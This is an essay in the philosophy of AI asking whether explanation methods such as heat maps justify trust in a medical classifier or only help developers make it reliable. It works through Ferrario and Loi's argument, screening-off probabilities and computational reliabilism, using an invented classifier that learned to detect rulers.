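# Does Explainability Justify Trust in AI, or Only Help to Make AI Reliable?

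## What is trusted, what would justify it, and where explanations come in

An AI system is explainable if people can get an account of why it gave a particular output or of how it works inside. Many current systems are not explainable, because they learn their behaviour from data and store what they learn as a mass of numbers that nobody, including their developers, can read as a set of reasons. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods to supply the missing explanations, and they often defend this work by saying that explanations foster trust. Whether explanations do so depends on what trust is and what would justify it.

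In an invented case, a company trains a classifier to label skin lesions in photographs from a hospital archive as cancerous or harmless. It labels 95% of the archive photographs held out of training correctly. Then a developer runs an explanation method that colours each photograph by how much each region contributed to the output, and it highlights the ruler beside the lesion. The hospital's dermatologists had mostly used rulers to measure lesions they already suspected were cancerous, so a classifier could score well on the archive by detecting rulers. The developers cut the rulers out of the training photographs, retrain the classifier and send the new version to a clinic. What reason does a doctor there now have to trust it?

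### Trust, monitoring and reliability

Most philosophers who write about trust between people treat it as reliance plus some "extra factor". *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the candidates for that factor, including goodwill, commitment and moral responsibility. A friend who breaks our trust by revealing a secret has betrayed us, while a car we merely rely on only disappoints us when it will not start. Since a classifier has no goodwill to show, some philosophers conclude that we can rely on AI but never trust it. Psychologists tend to start from a different definition. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes as a prominent basis for work on AI the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party.

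The sense of trust that fits the doctor's situation is narrower than either. It means relying on a system with little or no monitoring because one believes it is trustworthy. Monitoring means checking a system's outputs while relying on it. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) illustrates reliance with a physician who delegates prediction to a medical AI and accepts its predictions. If she also examines every lesion herself, or asks a colleague for a second look, she is monitoring the system.

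This account goes back to *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019), which distinguishes three attitudes. A person has "simple" trust in something if she is willing to rely on it without checking it, whatever she believes about it. "Reflective" trust is the belief that the thing is trustworthy. "Paradigmatic" trust combines the two. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) applies the scheme to medicine, describing four physicians who differ in what they believe about a system and how closely they check it. One has used it many times, knows its error patterns, has discussed its logic with the engineers, and has stopped checking. An enthusiast behaves the same way, but on the word of colleagues or because the software is pleasant to use. A third physician also thinks the system is useful but keeps checking, because a skilled physician ought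 to catch its obvious mistakes. A newcomer, a few days into the job, has no view of the system yet and checks it a great deal.

Durán and Pozzi object that we rely on plenty of things without constantly checking them, so it is unclear why giving up one's checks should turn reliance into trust. They seem right about the word "trust". Ferrario has since moved some way toward their view. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a measure of how efficiently one relies. But even if the doctor doesn't call her attitude trust, she can still ask whether she is entitled to stop checking.

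Whether she is entitled to trust a system has something to do with its reliability, which is how often it gives correct outputs over a stated class of cases. The class matters because a system can be reliable over one class and unreliable over another. Suppose that in the archive a ruler lay beside 95 of every 100 cancers and 5 of every 100 harmless lesions. A classifier that responded only to rulers would be right 95 times in 100. Now suppose the same classifier is used in a general practice where nobody uses rulers and 5 lesions in 100 are cancers. It would call every lesion harmless, so its reliability would be 95 per cent over all lesions in the practice but zero over cancers.

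According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020), people always trust a system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. The context is part of the contract, since a medical classifier can do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with unusual features.

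Ferrario and Loi read this capability as a form of reliability, and they identify trustworthiness with reliability, at least as a first approximation. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, instead call a system trustworthy to a person in a context if it works properly there and that person would be justified in believing so. A new cancer detector might then be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. On this definition, a good explanation could make the system more trustworthy to the oncologist without changing its outputs. Under Ferrario and Loi's definition, the explanation would improve the oncologist's grounds for trusting the system but not the system's trustworthiness. Their narrower definition is safer here because it separates the state of the system from anyone's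 reasons for believing in it.

### Justified trust and warranted trust

Trust is justified when it rests on good reasons to believe the system is trustworthy. Jacovi and Miller point out that some sociologists use the phrase differently, calling trust justified if the trusted person did not betray it. By that standard, a doctor who recklessly trusts a classifier has justified trust if the classifier happens to perform well. Good reasons need not be conclusive, so a doctor who has them can still be wrong about the classifier.

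Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would fall if the trustworthiness fell. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust a model, then handicapping the model or improving its predictions, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far it was warranted. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust that comes from an attractive interface. Well-funded teams tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two often occur together, but someone who trusts a model because of its interface would still trust it if it got worse.

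In the ruler case, trust can be justified without being warranted, or warranted without being justified. Suppose the clinic's testing office, which has an excellent record, sends the doctor a report in which the repaired classifier does very well on new photographs. She reads it carefully and stops checking. Unknown to her, a clerk attached the figures for another product. The repaired classifier happens to be just as good, so her belief is true, and she has a good reason for it. Her trust is justified but not warranted, because she would have received the same report and trusted the classifier just as much if the repair had failed. Ferrario and Loi compare this combination to a Gettier case, after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who showed in 1963 that a justified belief can be true only by luck. They think it has little practical interest, but they may be dismissing it too quickly, since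 mislabelled reports and test data from another version of a system are ordinary accidents.

Trust can also be warranted without being justified. Suppose the company's software displays a green badge only when the installed version has passed a demanding set of tests. The doctor knows nothing about the tests, but she finds the badge reassuring and stops checking. Had the repair failed, the badge would have been missing and she would have kept checking, so the classifier's reliability is among the causes of her trust. This makes her trust warranted, but it is not justified because she has no good reason for it. Ferrario and Loi's own example is less convincing. In it, a physician stops validating outputs because a new function lets him see summary statistics of the training data. Those statistics could look the same however badly the system performed, in which case his trust would also fail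 Jacovi and Miller's test.

Ferrario and Loi take trust that is both justified and warranted as their ideal. They caution that we can show that trustworthiness causes trust without showing that the amount of trust is right. A doctor whose confidence in a system doubles when its error rate drops slightly is responding to a real improvement, but she still trusts it too much.

### Kinds of explanation method

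An explanation method is a procedure for showing people why a model gave an output or how it works inside. The coloured photograph in the ruler case comes from feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share in the output. The result is usually a heat map for images, and a list of weights for a table of patient data. Durán and Pozzi describe how LIME, a widely used method of this kind, fits a simple model around a single prediction. If a system predicts flu, LIME's output might list "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it. They also retell an example involving a related method, Quantitative Input Influence. A classifier had labelled a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as a low earner despite $14,000 in capital gains, even though only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 were in that group. The influence scores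 linked the label to his marital status, relationship and education, rather than to his origin, which one might have suspected.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, an applicant might learn that the bank's system would have approved her loan if her income had been somewhat higher, which also gives her something to aim for. In the ruler case, the explanation would be that the system would have classified the same photograph as harmless if the ruler had been painted out.

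Some models, such as a short decision tree, a handful of rules, or a weighted sum of a few measurements, are simple enough to understand without a separate explanation method. They quickly become harder to read as they grow. Ferrario and Loi doubt that a tree with a thousand nodes is any more interpretable than other models. A reader also has to know what good reasoning about the task would look like. A layperson who can follow every branch of a small tree for diagnosing melanoma may have no idea whether the branches make medical sense.

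Other researchers study the network's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes between input and output. They may examine single artificial neurons, or train a small second model to recover some property from those patterns, a technique called probing. If a probe can predict from the classifier's patterns whether the photograph contains a ruler, those patterns contain information about rulers, though the classifier may not be using it.

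Finally, language models can give explanations in ordinary prose, and many now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These explanations are the easiest kind to read, but they are also output from the system being examined, and they may not match what produced the answer. The degree to which an explanation reports what actually drives the output is called its faithfulness, which is also a question for heat maps and counterfactuals.

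### What "explainability fosters trust" can mean

Kästner and colleagues use the name "Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis" for the belief that explainability is a suitable means of producing trust. They cite nearly seventy works that connect the two. Some of the claims they quote are strong ("In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability"), while others are hedged and refer to an "appropriate level of trust". Ferrario and Loi list the verbs that writers use for what explanations do to trust, which include "engender", "increase", "generate", "gain" and "build".

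These phrases can express at least three claims. The first, about attitudes, is that people trust a system more when they receive explanations. Experiments on users have to settle this, and Visser and colleagues describe the results so far as mixed. The second, about engineering, is that explanations help developers build systems that make fewer mistakes. The third, about evidence, is that explainability gives someone a reason to believe that a system is reliable.

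Jacovi and Miller had already split the slogan up in a slightly different way. They say explainable AI aims to make systems more trustworthy, to raise people's trust in trustworthy systems, and to raise their distrust of untrustworthy ones. This is an improvement because it allows for explanations that should lower people's trust. Kästner and colleagues similarly list reasons why an explanation may fail to raise trust. The person may already trust the system as much as possible, or may not understand the explanation, or the explanation may reveal a fault.

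The ruler case has the last of these features, and it shows that the three claims are distinct. A doctor who saw the first heat map would rightly have trusted the classifier less. If the repair worked, the same heat map helped to make the classifier more reliable. Neither fact settles what reason the doctor at the clinic now has to trust it. She could point to the story of the repair, to a new heat map whose bright patch lies on the lesion, or to a score on fresh photographs without rulers, and some of these may be much better reasons than others. A survey of doctors would not tell us how good each reason is. As Kästner and colleagues say, what people believe and whether they feel justified are questions for psychology, but whether a belief would be justified is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justification.

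Philosophers and computer scientists disagree on that question. Kästner and colleagues expect accurate explanations to help, because understanding a system often makes it easier to judge how well it works. Jacovi and Miller allow two routes to warranted trust. A person can understand the model's true reasoning and find that it matches what she already considers good reasoning about the task, or she can rely on a sound evaluation of the model's behaviour. Similarly, we might trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses. Ferrario and Loi think that when we trust the AI itself, the evaluation is what justifies our trust, and that explanations used in a repair like the one to the ruler classifier make an "indirect and inessential" contribution.

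## The argument that explainability contributes only indirectly

Ferrario and Loi propose that explainability fosters trust in an AI system if and only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and people monitor the system less because of that belief than they would have without the explanations. A physician might, for example, read about a system's good test results in a journal and rightly think it reliable, but not be free to check its outputs and wish she were. She hardly monitors the system, but she lacks the kind of trust Ferrario and Loi have in mind, because her belief is not the reason she monitors it so little.

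For explainability to foster trust in the ruler classifier, then, it would have to be a sign that the classifier is reliable, and it would have to entitle the doctor to relax her checks. Ferrario and Loi think neither is plausible, although they are more hopeful about cases where people trust an AI together with its user. They scatter their reasons across three sections and two long footnotes and never number them, but the argument seems to be this:

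1. Explainability fosters trust in an AI system only if it supports a justified belief that the system is reliable and thereby justifies monitoring it less.
2. An explanation of how a system produced its outputs is not a measure of how often they are correct.
3. Someone who uses explanations to check a system's outputs while relying on it is monitoring the system.
4. So explanations can raise justified trust only in later use, and only if they have led to a reliability gain in debugging.
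5. People are justified in believing in a reliability gain only if they assess it by methods that are sound on grounds independent of the explanations.
6. So explainability makes only an indirect and inessential contribution to justified trust.

Debugging here means finding and removing the cause of a system's errors, and a reliability gain is the increase in reliability after a repair. In the ruler case, the heat map led the developers to the rulers, and they cut the rulers out and retrained the classifier. If the repair worked, the heat map contributed to trust. But the doctor needs a reason to think it worked. The heat map doesn't give her one, because it shows the old fault, but a test on new photographs might. Ferrario and Loi say that once the developers have an improved model, only that model's reliability justifies trusting it.

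When Ferrario and Loi write about debugging, they call the contribution of explanations indirect because explanations help to make the system itself better, while something else gives people reason to believe that it is better. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) restates their argument but explains "indirect" differently, saying that for Ferrario and Loi, explanations support trust indirectly because they generally make the interaction between people and AI more trustworthy. Ferrario and Loi do hold a similar view, but about the AI and its user taken together.

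They took a milder position in an earlier draft, *The Meaning of "Explainability Fosters Trust in AI"* (2021). According to Pedeferri's summary, the draft accepted that explainability in theory justifies beliefs about a system's trustworthiness, because it leaves people better informed about the system's components and results. But it held that explanations meeting the standards of the time did not justify physicians in monitoring the system less. This left open the possibility that better explanation methods would solve the problem. The 2022 version rules that out, because even a perfect explanation of every output would not show how many were correct, and a physician who studied the explanations would still be monitoring the system.

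### Does monitoring rule out trust?

Premise 3 covers a doctor who pauses at a surprising output, calls up a heat map and decides whether to treat the output as an error. Ferrario and Loi count this as monitoring, which seems right, so she trusts the classifier less while doing it. She could also check the classifier by examining the quality of the data or analysing past errors, and neither requires an explanation method. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for justifiably monitoring a system less.

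In a footnote, they raise the obvious worry that we often come to trust something by checking it for a while. If the doctor has looked closely at the classifier's outputs for six months and nothing has gone wrong, surely she may look less closely in the seventh. They reply that monitoring cannot retrospectively raise the trust she had during those six months. They grant that explainability can raise trust in future interactions, but only if it has led to a gain in reliability during debugging.

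The first part of this reply is correct but doesn't address the worry, which was about the seventh month. The second part looks false as it stands. Suppose nobody changes the classifier during the six months, and the doctor compares 300 of its outputs with biopsy results and finds 290 of them correct. The classifier is no more reliable than before, but she now has a decent reason to check it less. Ferrario and Loi ought to agree, because elsewhere in the same paper they suggest that a physician could form a justified belief in a system's reliability by comparing its diagnoses with the ones he would have made unaided. Ferrario has since said explicitly that monitoring can give people reasons to monitor less in later interactions.

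So premise 4 is too strong. Explanations can lead to a justified rise in trust through debugging, but they can also play a part in a period of checking, for instance by helping the doctor decide which outputs to send for biopsy. Ferrario and Loi could reasonably answer that the record of 290 correct outputs justifies her trust, and that the heat maps she looked at along the way add nothing to that justification. But this answer relies on the idea behind premise 5, that explanations stop contributing to the justification once somebody has counted the correct outputs, and not on whether looking at a heat map counts as monitoring.

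Ferrario's later view of trust supports the same conclusion. He describes a lung specialist, Bob, whose hospital requires him to carry out a fixed series of checks on an AI however well he knows it. Under the 2022 definition, Bob's trust cannot grow, because he cannot reduce his monitoring. Ferrario now holds that it can, because trust also rises with a person's confidence in the system. If so, explanations might increase the trust of someone who keeps using them every day, provided they give him good reason to be more confident. Whether they do has to be settled by evidence rather than by the definition of trust.

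### The patient's objection

Ferrario and Loi consider an objection involving a patient who learns that developers used explanation methods to test and calibrate an AI's accuracy while building it. This seems to give her a reason to trust the AI to make decisions by itself, regardless of her physician's skill in using it.

Ferrario and Loi reply that nobody needs explanation methods to assess reliability. Explanations may give testers useful rules of thumb and make debugging easier, but testers can ultimately establish how reliable the system is without them. After debugging, developers can give physicians, and in principle the public, many indicators of reliability that do not involve explanations. Physicians may find these harder to accept without an explanation, but Ferrario and Loi treat that as a fact about psychology. They say it would be unjustified to regard an explainable model tested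 on limited datasets as more reliable than an unexplainable one that has succeeded in many more, and more diverse, cases.

The comparison is persuasive. A classifier with no heat maps that had been tested on 20,000 photographs from thirty hospitals would be a better choice than one with heat maps that had been tested on 200 photographs from a single hospital. But the patient said only that the examination gave her a reason, not that explanations outweigh a much larger test. Even if a court could convict on one witness's testimony and found a second witness less convincing, the second witness's testimony would not necessarily be worthless. To show that the patient is wrong, Ferrario and Loi would have to show that the examination adds nothing to the test results, not just that we could manage without it.

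### Screening off

Ferrario and Loi do not state their argument in terms of probability, but this stronger claim has a standard form. Let R be the claim that the classifier is reliable enough for the clinic. Let T be the claim that it passed an independent test, say by labelling at least 950 of 1,000 fresh photographs correctly. Let D be the claim that the developers debugged it with explanations. The stronger claim is then

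P(R | T, D) = P(R | T).

The left side is the probability that the classifier is reliable enough, given that it passed the test and that the developers used explanations. The right side is the probability that it is reliable enough, given only that it passed. When the two are equal, philosophers say that T *screens off* D from R, which means that once we know T, learning D no longer changes the probability of R.

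In terms of frequencies, the equation means that among classifiers that pass the test, those debugged with explanations turn out to be reliable enough just as often as the others. This would hold trivially if the test covered every photograph the clinic will ever take and the pass mark were the clinic's own standard, because every classifier that passed would then be reliable enough. It would also hold for a smaller test if the way the developers made their repair were unrelated to whatever the test left uncertain. It would fail if classifiers debugged with explanations did better, or worse, than the others on kinds of photograph that the test missed. Whether the equation holds therefore depends on the test and the repair, and we cannot establish it by thinking about what trust means.

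The notion has a history in debates about explanation. Roche and Sober argue in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* (2013) that once we have an observation, the fact that a hypothesis would explain it is not further evidence for the hypothesis. Suppose we want to know how likely it is that a person who developed lung cancer after 50 had smoked heavily before then. Records of many patients give us an estimate, and the estimate stays the same when someone adds that heavy smoking would explain the cancer. This doesn't support Ferrario and Loi, because Roche and Sober are writing about a relation between a hypothesis and an observation, whereas D is an ordinary fact about what some developers did.

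Their paper does contain a warning that applies here. Suppose each organism in a species has one parent, and a parent's having some trait screens off the grandparent's having it from the child's having it. Once we know that the parent has the trait, we learn nothing more about the child by looking at the grandparent. Roche and Sober point out that it would be wrong to conclude that the grandparent's trait is no evidence about the child, since it may be very good evidence for someone who has never seen the parent.

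### Four conclusions

The phrase "indirect and inessential", together with a remark by Ferrario and Loi about what matters to physicians, covers four conclusions that are easy to confuse but need different premises.

One claim is that explanations contribute causally to reliability. The developers used the heat map to find the fault, and their repair worked, which is enough to show that the heat map helped to make the classifier more reliable. A further claim is that the contribution is *only* causal, meaning that the developers' use of explanations is not also a reason to believe that the repaired classifier is reliable. Supporting this further claim requires showing that the use of explanations is not evidence of reliability.

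Ferrario and Loi need the screening-off equation to show that an explanation is not evidence, at least for someone who knows the test result. Premise 5 does not establish that equation. It requires the test to be sound on grounds independent of the explanations, and a test can meet that requirement without screening off anything. Independence is also what allows one piece of evidence to add to another, as when a second witness can add to the first because the two have never met.

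The equation doesn't follow from Premise 2 either. A heat map doesn't measure reliability, but it can still be evidence about it. The first heat map was a strong reason to expect the classifier to fail where nobody uses rulers. Before the developers look for a fault, the probability that the classifier is reliable is an average of the probability if they find one and the probability if they don't, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if finding a fault would lower the probability, finding none must raise it, if only slightly. An examination that could have revealed a fault is therefore evidence whatever its result. Ferrario and Loi need the test result to make all such evidence redundant. That may be close to true for a very large and varied test, but they offer no argument that it holds for the tests developers actually run.

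Even where the equation holds, D may matter later. McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, object to Roche and Sober that a fact can leave a probability unchanged and still make it more resilient, meaning less likely to change when new evidence comes in. As Roche and Sober note in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, McCain and Poston grant the equation in cases like that of smoking and cancer, so the two sides disagree about whether the equation settles what counts as evidence. With a repaired classifier, knowing the history may instead make the doctor's belief less resilient. Suppose two doctors are equally confident in the classifier after reading the test report, but only one knows about the rulers. In the first month it wrongly labels two harmless lesions as cancerous, and both photographs have a ruler in them. The doctor who knows about the rulers suspects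 that the repair has failed, while the other sees roughly the number of errors the test led her to expect.

The conclusion that explanations are *not necessary* is much easier to defend. It requires only that independent tests exist and are good enough to justify trust by themselves, so it doesn't depend on the screening-off equation. Ferrario and Loi say that established methods of validation exist and that developers typically follow them. Baron reaches the same conclusion by another route in *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), granting that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability but arguing that the kinds appropriate for AI do not. According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron thinks we can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if we have a sound inductive basis for doing so, while his critic Fan thinks their opacity disqualifies them. Robertson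 finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

The testing office can verify the ruler repair without looking at any heat maps, so verification does not depend on the explanation. But the repair itself may well have depended on it. If nobody had seen the first heat map, the company might have shipped a ruler detector, and there would be no reliable classifier to verify. Perhaps the developers would have found the fault another way, for instance by noticing errors on photographs without rulers. That is a question about debugging, and premise 5 has no bearing on it. So calling explanation methods inessential in Ferrario and Loi's sense would not give a hospital a reason to tell its suppliers to stop using them.

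Finally, Ferrario and Loi write that it is "entirely irrelevant" to the physician whether developers used explanation methods in debugging, because he cares only that the AI is accurate. They limit this to physicians who take no further part in finding errors. Even so, it is their boldest claim, and their reason for it is weak. A physician who cares only about accuracy should be interested in anything that bears on accuracy, just as a person who cares only whether a used car will start can sensibly ask for its service record.

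They may not be distinguishing carefully enough between reliability and evidence of reliability. If the physician knew exactly how reliable the improved model was, he could learn nothing more about its reliability from its history. But at best he has a test result, so the history is irrelevant to his belief only if he has seen that result and the history adds no further evidence of reliability once he has.

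### Someone who has not seen the test

Many patients, and no doubt some doctors, never see a test report. For them, the screening-off equation does not settle whether D is evidence. Roche's *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* (2014) gives a condition under which it is. Applied to the classifier, D raises the probability of R if D makes it more likely that the classifier passed the test, passing makes it more likely that the classifier is reliable enough, and D does not make reliability less likely, either among classifiers that pass or among those that fail.

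For example, suppose that 80 per cent of classifiers debugged with explanations pass the test, compared with 50 per cent of those debugged in other ways. However they were debugged, 90 per cent of the classifiers that pass are reliable enough, as are 30 per cent of those that fail. The equation then holds exactly, and a doctor who has read the test report can ignore how the classifier was debugged. But if a patient who has not read the report learns that the developers used explanations, she should put the probability that the classifier is reliable enough at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 per cent. If she learns that they did not, she should put it at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60 per cent.

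The last part of the condition is needed, as Roche shows with a card example adapted from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. Someone draws a card from a full deck and tells us it is black. This makes it more likely that the card is the ace of spades, which is certainly an ace. Yet the chance of an ace is still 1 in 13, because if the card is not the ace of spades, learning that it is black lowers the chance of an ace from 3 in 51 to 1 in 25.

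Debugging can behave like the black card. Perhaps classifiers that fail the test even after their developers have studied the explanations tend to have faults that are especially hard to fix. In that case D makes reliability less likely among the failures, and Roche's condition no longer guarantees that D is evidence for R, although D may still be evidence for R. Whether D is good news also depends on what the patient is comparing the classifier with. Learning that developers debugged a system tells her that it had a fault, which could be bad news if she had assumed it never had one. If she already knows about the rulers and wonders how the developers dealt with them, hearing that they used explanations is more likely to be good news.

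Ferrario and Loi's remarks about proxies seem to commit them to most of this. They say that public trust in AI may be justified by "valid proxies, such as brand reputation". They also call explainability a meaningful proxy for the reliability of an AI together with its user, arguing that large amounts of test data about such pairs are hard to produce and unlikely to reach patients. The principle appears to be that people who cannot see the test data may rely on something that tends to accompany reliability. That principle also applies to the AI alone if a company keeps its test results confidential, since patients cannot see those either. And if a company's good name can justify some trust in its classifier, it is hard to see why the company's work on the classifier could not.

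Ferrario and Loi might answer that the results for an AI alone could in principle be made public. But that would not mean the patient had read them. She would still need some reason to think that developers who debug with explanations tend to produce more reliable systems, and the remarks about proxies do not commit Ferrario and Loi to that claim. If she has such a reason, her trust can be justified to a modest degree. It would still be poorly warranted, because she could have heard the same story about the heat map and the rulers if the repair had failed.

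## Deciding whether evidence of reliability is enough for trust

Ferrario and Loi think that if the doctor at the clinic has read a good test report on the repaired classifier, she has the reason she needs to believe it is reliable. Several philosophers have argued that such a report can be enough even for someone who has no idea how the classifier works. The most developed defence of this view is a theory called computational reliabilism.

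### Computational reliabilism

The theory developed from process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman made prominent. According to process reliabilists, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with eyesight. Few people can explain how their eyes and brains lead them to believe that a door is closed, but the belief is justified because eyesight is usually right about such things.

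Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Durán and Jongsma extended it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine a system called dose-AI, which calculates doses of chemotherapy. The staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, without retracing the calculation, because dose-AI is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

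The staff still need a way to tell whether dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Formanek proposed four sources of evidence, which they call reliability indicators. Developers can compare a system's results with known solutions and experimental data (verification and validation). They can check whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of a poor simplification (robustness analysis). They can look at how well similar methods of designing and running algorithms have worked before. They can also draw on expert judgement, which interests Durán and Jongsma most because medicine depends heavily on it.

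Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, now sorts the indicators into three kinds. *Technical performance* covers accuracy, error rates, and how developers collect data and treat errors. For example, developers might compare a system's forecast of a patient's disease with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. A well-known failure of this kind is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose makers tested its software too little to catch bugs that gave patients overdoses.

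*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how well an algorithm incorporates accepted concepts, theories and expertise. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, which relied on a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. Researchers used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. *Social construction of reliability* is the process in which a community debates an algorithm's outputs and decides which to accept. After the baricitinib result, other researchers warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with already weak immune systems. The original team largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported the drug.

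Durán denies that technical performance is enough without the other two. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the first score did not come from overfitting. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because it classifies people as criminals without support from psychology, law or the social study of crime.

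Durán takes the score to mean that the network labelled about 95 per cent of faces correctly. Strictly, it means that, given one photograph from each group, the network would have about a 95 per cent chance of ranking the two correctly. This mistake doesn't affect his argument, but the argument has another problem. If the network really could sort strangers' photographs with very few errors, it would be reliable for that class of cases even without a theory of crime to support it. Durán himself mentions Ptolemy's model of the planets, which made accurate predictions although it was wrong about how planets move.

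The missing theory matters instead because it should make us doubt that the classifier would score as well on other photographs. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out differences in lighting, angle and clothing between the two sets of photographs. But someone who knows of no good reason for faces to reveal criminality will suspect that they missed something, just as the makers of the skin classifier missed the rulers. Durán says that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not merely a track record. Background knowledge helps us judge whether a track record indicates that propensity.

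Computational reliabilism therefore supports Ferrario and Loi's claim that people can justifiably trust a system nobody can explain, but not the claim that test results alone justify that trust. Durán's indicators also include the treatment of errors and the expertise of developers. A computational reliabilist could count how the developers found and removed the rulers as a direct, though modest, reason to believe that the repaired classifier is reliable.

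Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about the role of explanation methods, which they say provide transparency. In their abstract, more transparency is "not always necessary", but later in the paper they call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. If the later remark is taken literally, their project would fail, because no system without an explanation method could be shown to be reliable. They probably mean that transparency is one useful indicator among several. Replying to commentators in *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe computational reliabilism as a "genuine alternative to transparency" that does not require examining the algorithm's inner workings. They also say that people can add indicators, such as measures of a system's uncertainty, and rank them. That fits the reading of transparency as one indicator among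 several, although they never retract the claim that it is necessary.

Reliabilists' main objection to transparency is that it leads to a regress. If a heat map shows a doctor how a classifier works, she needs a reason to believe the heat map, and the method that produced it may be as opaque as the classifier. This is an odd worry for reliabilists to take so seriously. If evidence of reliability can justify trust in an opaque classifier, it should also be able to justify trust in an opaque explanation method, and the regress stops there.

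### The comparison with medicine

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, recounts a simpler case that Alex John London made in a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though it remains uncertain why it works. Doctors have also harmed patients by choosing treatments based on theories that turned out to be false. London concludes that we should choose algorithms as we ought to choose treatments, by how well they perform in rigorous trials and not by how well we understand them.

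Buijsman objects that a classifier, unlike a pill, is a tool for making decisions. It is closer to an MRI scanner, whose workings people can explain in detail. A doctor who doesn't know why lithium works can still give reasons for prescribing it, but the main one is that it has helped similar patients. She could give the same kind of reason for accepting the classifier's output, namely that it has been right about similar lesions. Buijsman allows that we may value doctors and machines more for their record of good decisions than for their ability to explain those decisions.

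A more serious difference is that a classifier may be less likely than a drug to remain reliable in a new setting. A new camera or a new way of photographing lesions can change how often a classifier is right, but neither would affect how well aspirin works. Durán describes how Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs came close to the judgement of local clinicians in South Korea and Denmark. London's comparison supports trusting a well-tested classifier, but one trial in one country may be weaker evidence for a classifier than for a drug.

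Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use paracetamol to make a similar point, since we still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They put more weight than London does on institutions. People trust an approved drug both because it has gone through large trials and because they believe the regulator cares about patients' safety. Without that belief, the same trial results would reassure them less.

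According to Buijsman, Maya Krishnan (2020) goes through the purposes that explanations are supposed to serve and argues that we can achieve most of them by other means. Reliabilism may already explain how we can be justified in believing a model's outputs. To prevent discrimination, we can examine the training data and compare outcomes between groups. If a doctor and a classifier disagree, it may help to find out which features each relied on, and Krishnan thinks we can do this by testing the classifier, without following the steps of its computation.

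When Krishnan discusses disagreement, she concedes a role for finding out which features a classifier relies on, which is what the heat map was for. So she is really objecting to the demand to follow a computation step by step. She also describes interpretability as "one tool among many" that may help against discrimination. Her argument suggests that explanations are not essential for many purposes, but they could still be the best tool for some. Buijsman suspects that they are the best tool for judging whether to believe a particular output.

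### Internalism and externalism

If the classifier has an excellent record, must the doctor know about it for her trust in it to be justified? Internalists about justification think that whatever justifies a person's belief must be accessible to her, for instance as evidence she has. Externalists deny this. Process reliabilists, for example, think a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, even if the believer doesn't know that it is. Smart and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman in which a novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly believe they are looking at a pink-spotted flycatcher. Reliabilists say that only the expert's belief is justified, because she recognises birds reliably, even if she can't say how, while the novice is guessing.

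The doctor who stopped checking because of the green badge is a harder case. An internalist would say that her trust was unjustified because she did not know that the badge depended on demanding tests. An externalist could say that it was justified because relying on the badge was in fact a good way of forming beliefs about the classifier.

Durán calls computational reliabilism an externalist theory, by which he means that its indicators are external to the *algorithm*. In his terms, a heat map is internal and a test report is external. This distinction is separate from what the doctor knows. If she has read the test report, she has evidence, which is what internalists in the usual sense ask for. Needing reasons for her belief wouldn't mean she needs an explanation of how the classifier works, because her reasons can be entirely about its results.

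Ferrario and Loi think that tested reliability satisfies both internalists and externalists about justification. A doctor who has read a sound report has evidence that the classifier is reliable, which satisfies internalists. Careful testing also tends to produce true beliefs about how reliable classifiers are, which satisfies externalists. The doctor can therefore be justified in believing the report's conclusion whichever theory is correct.

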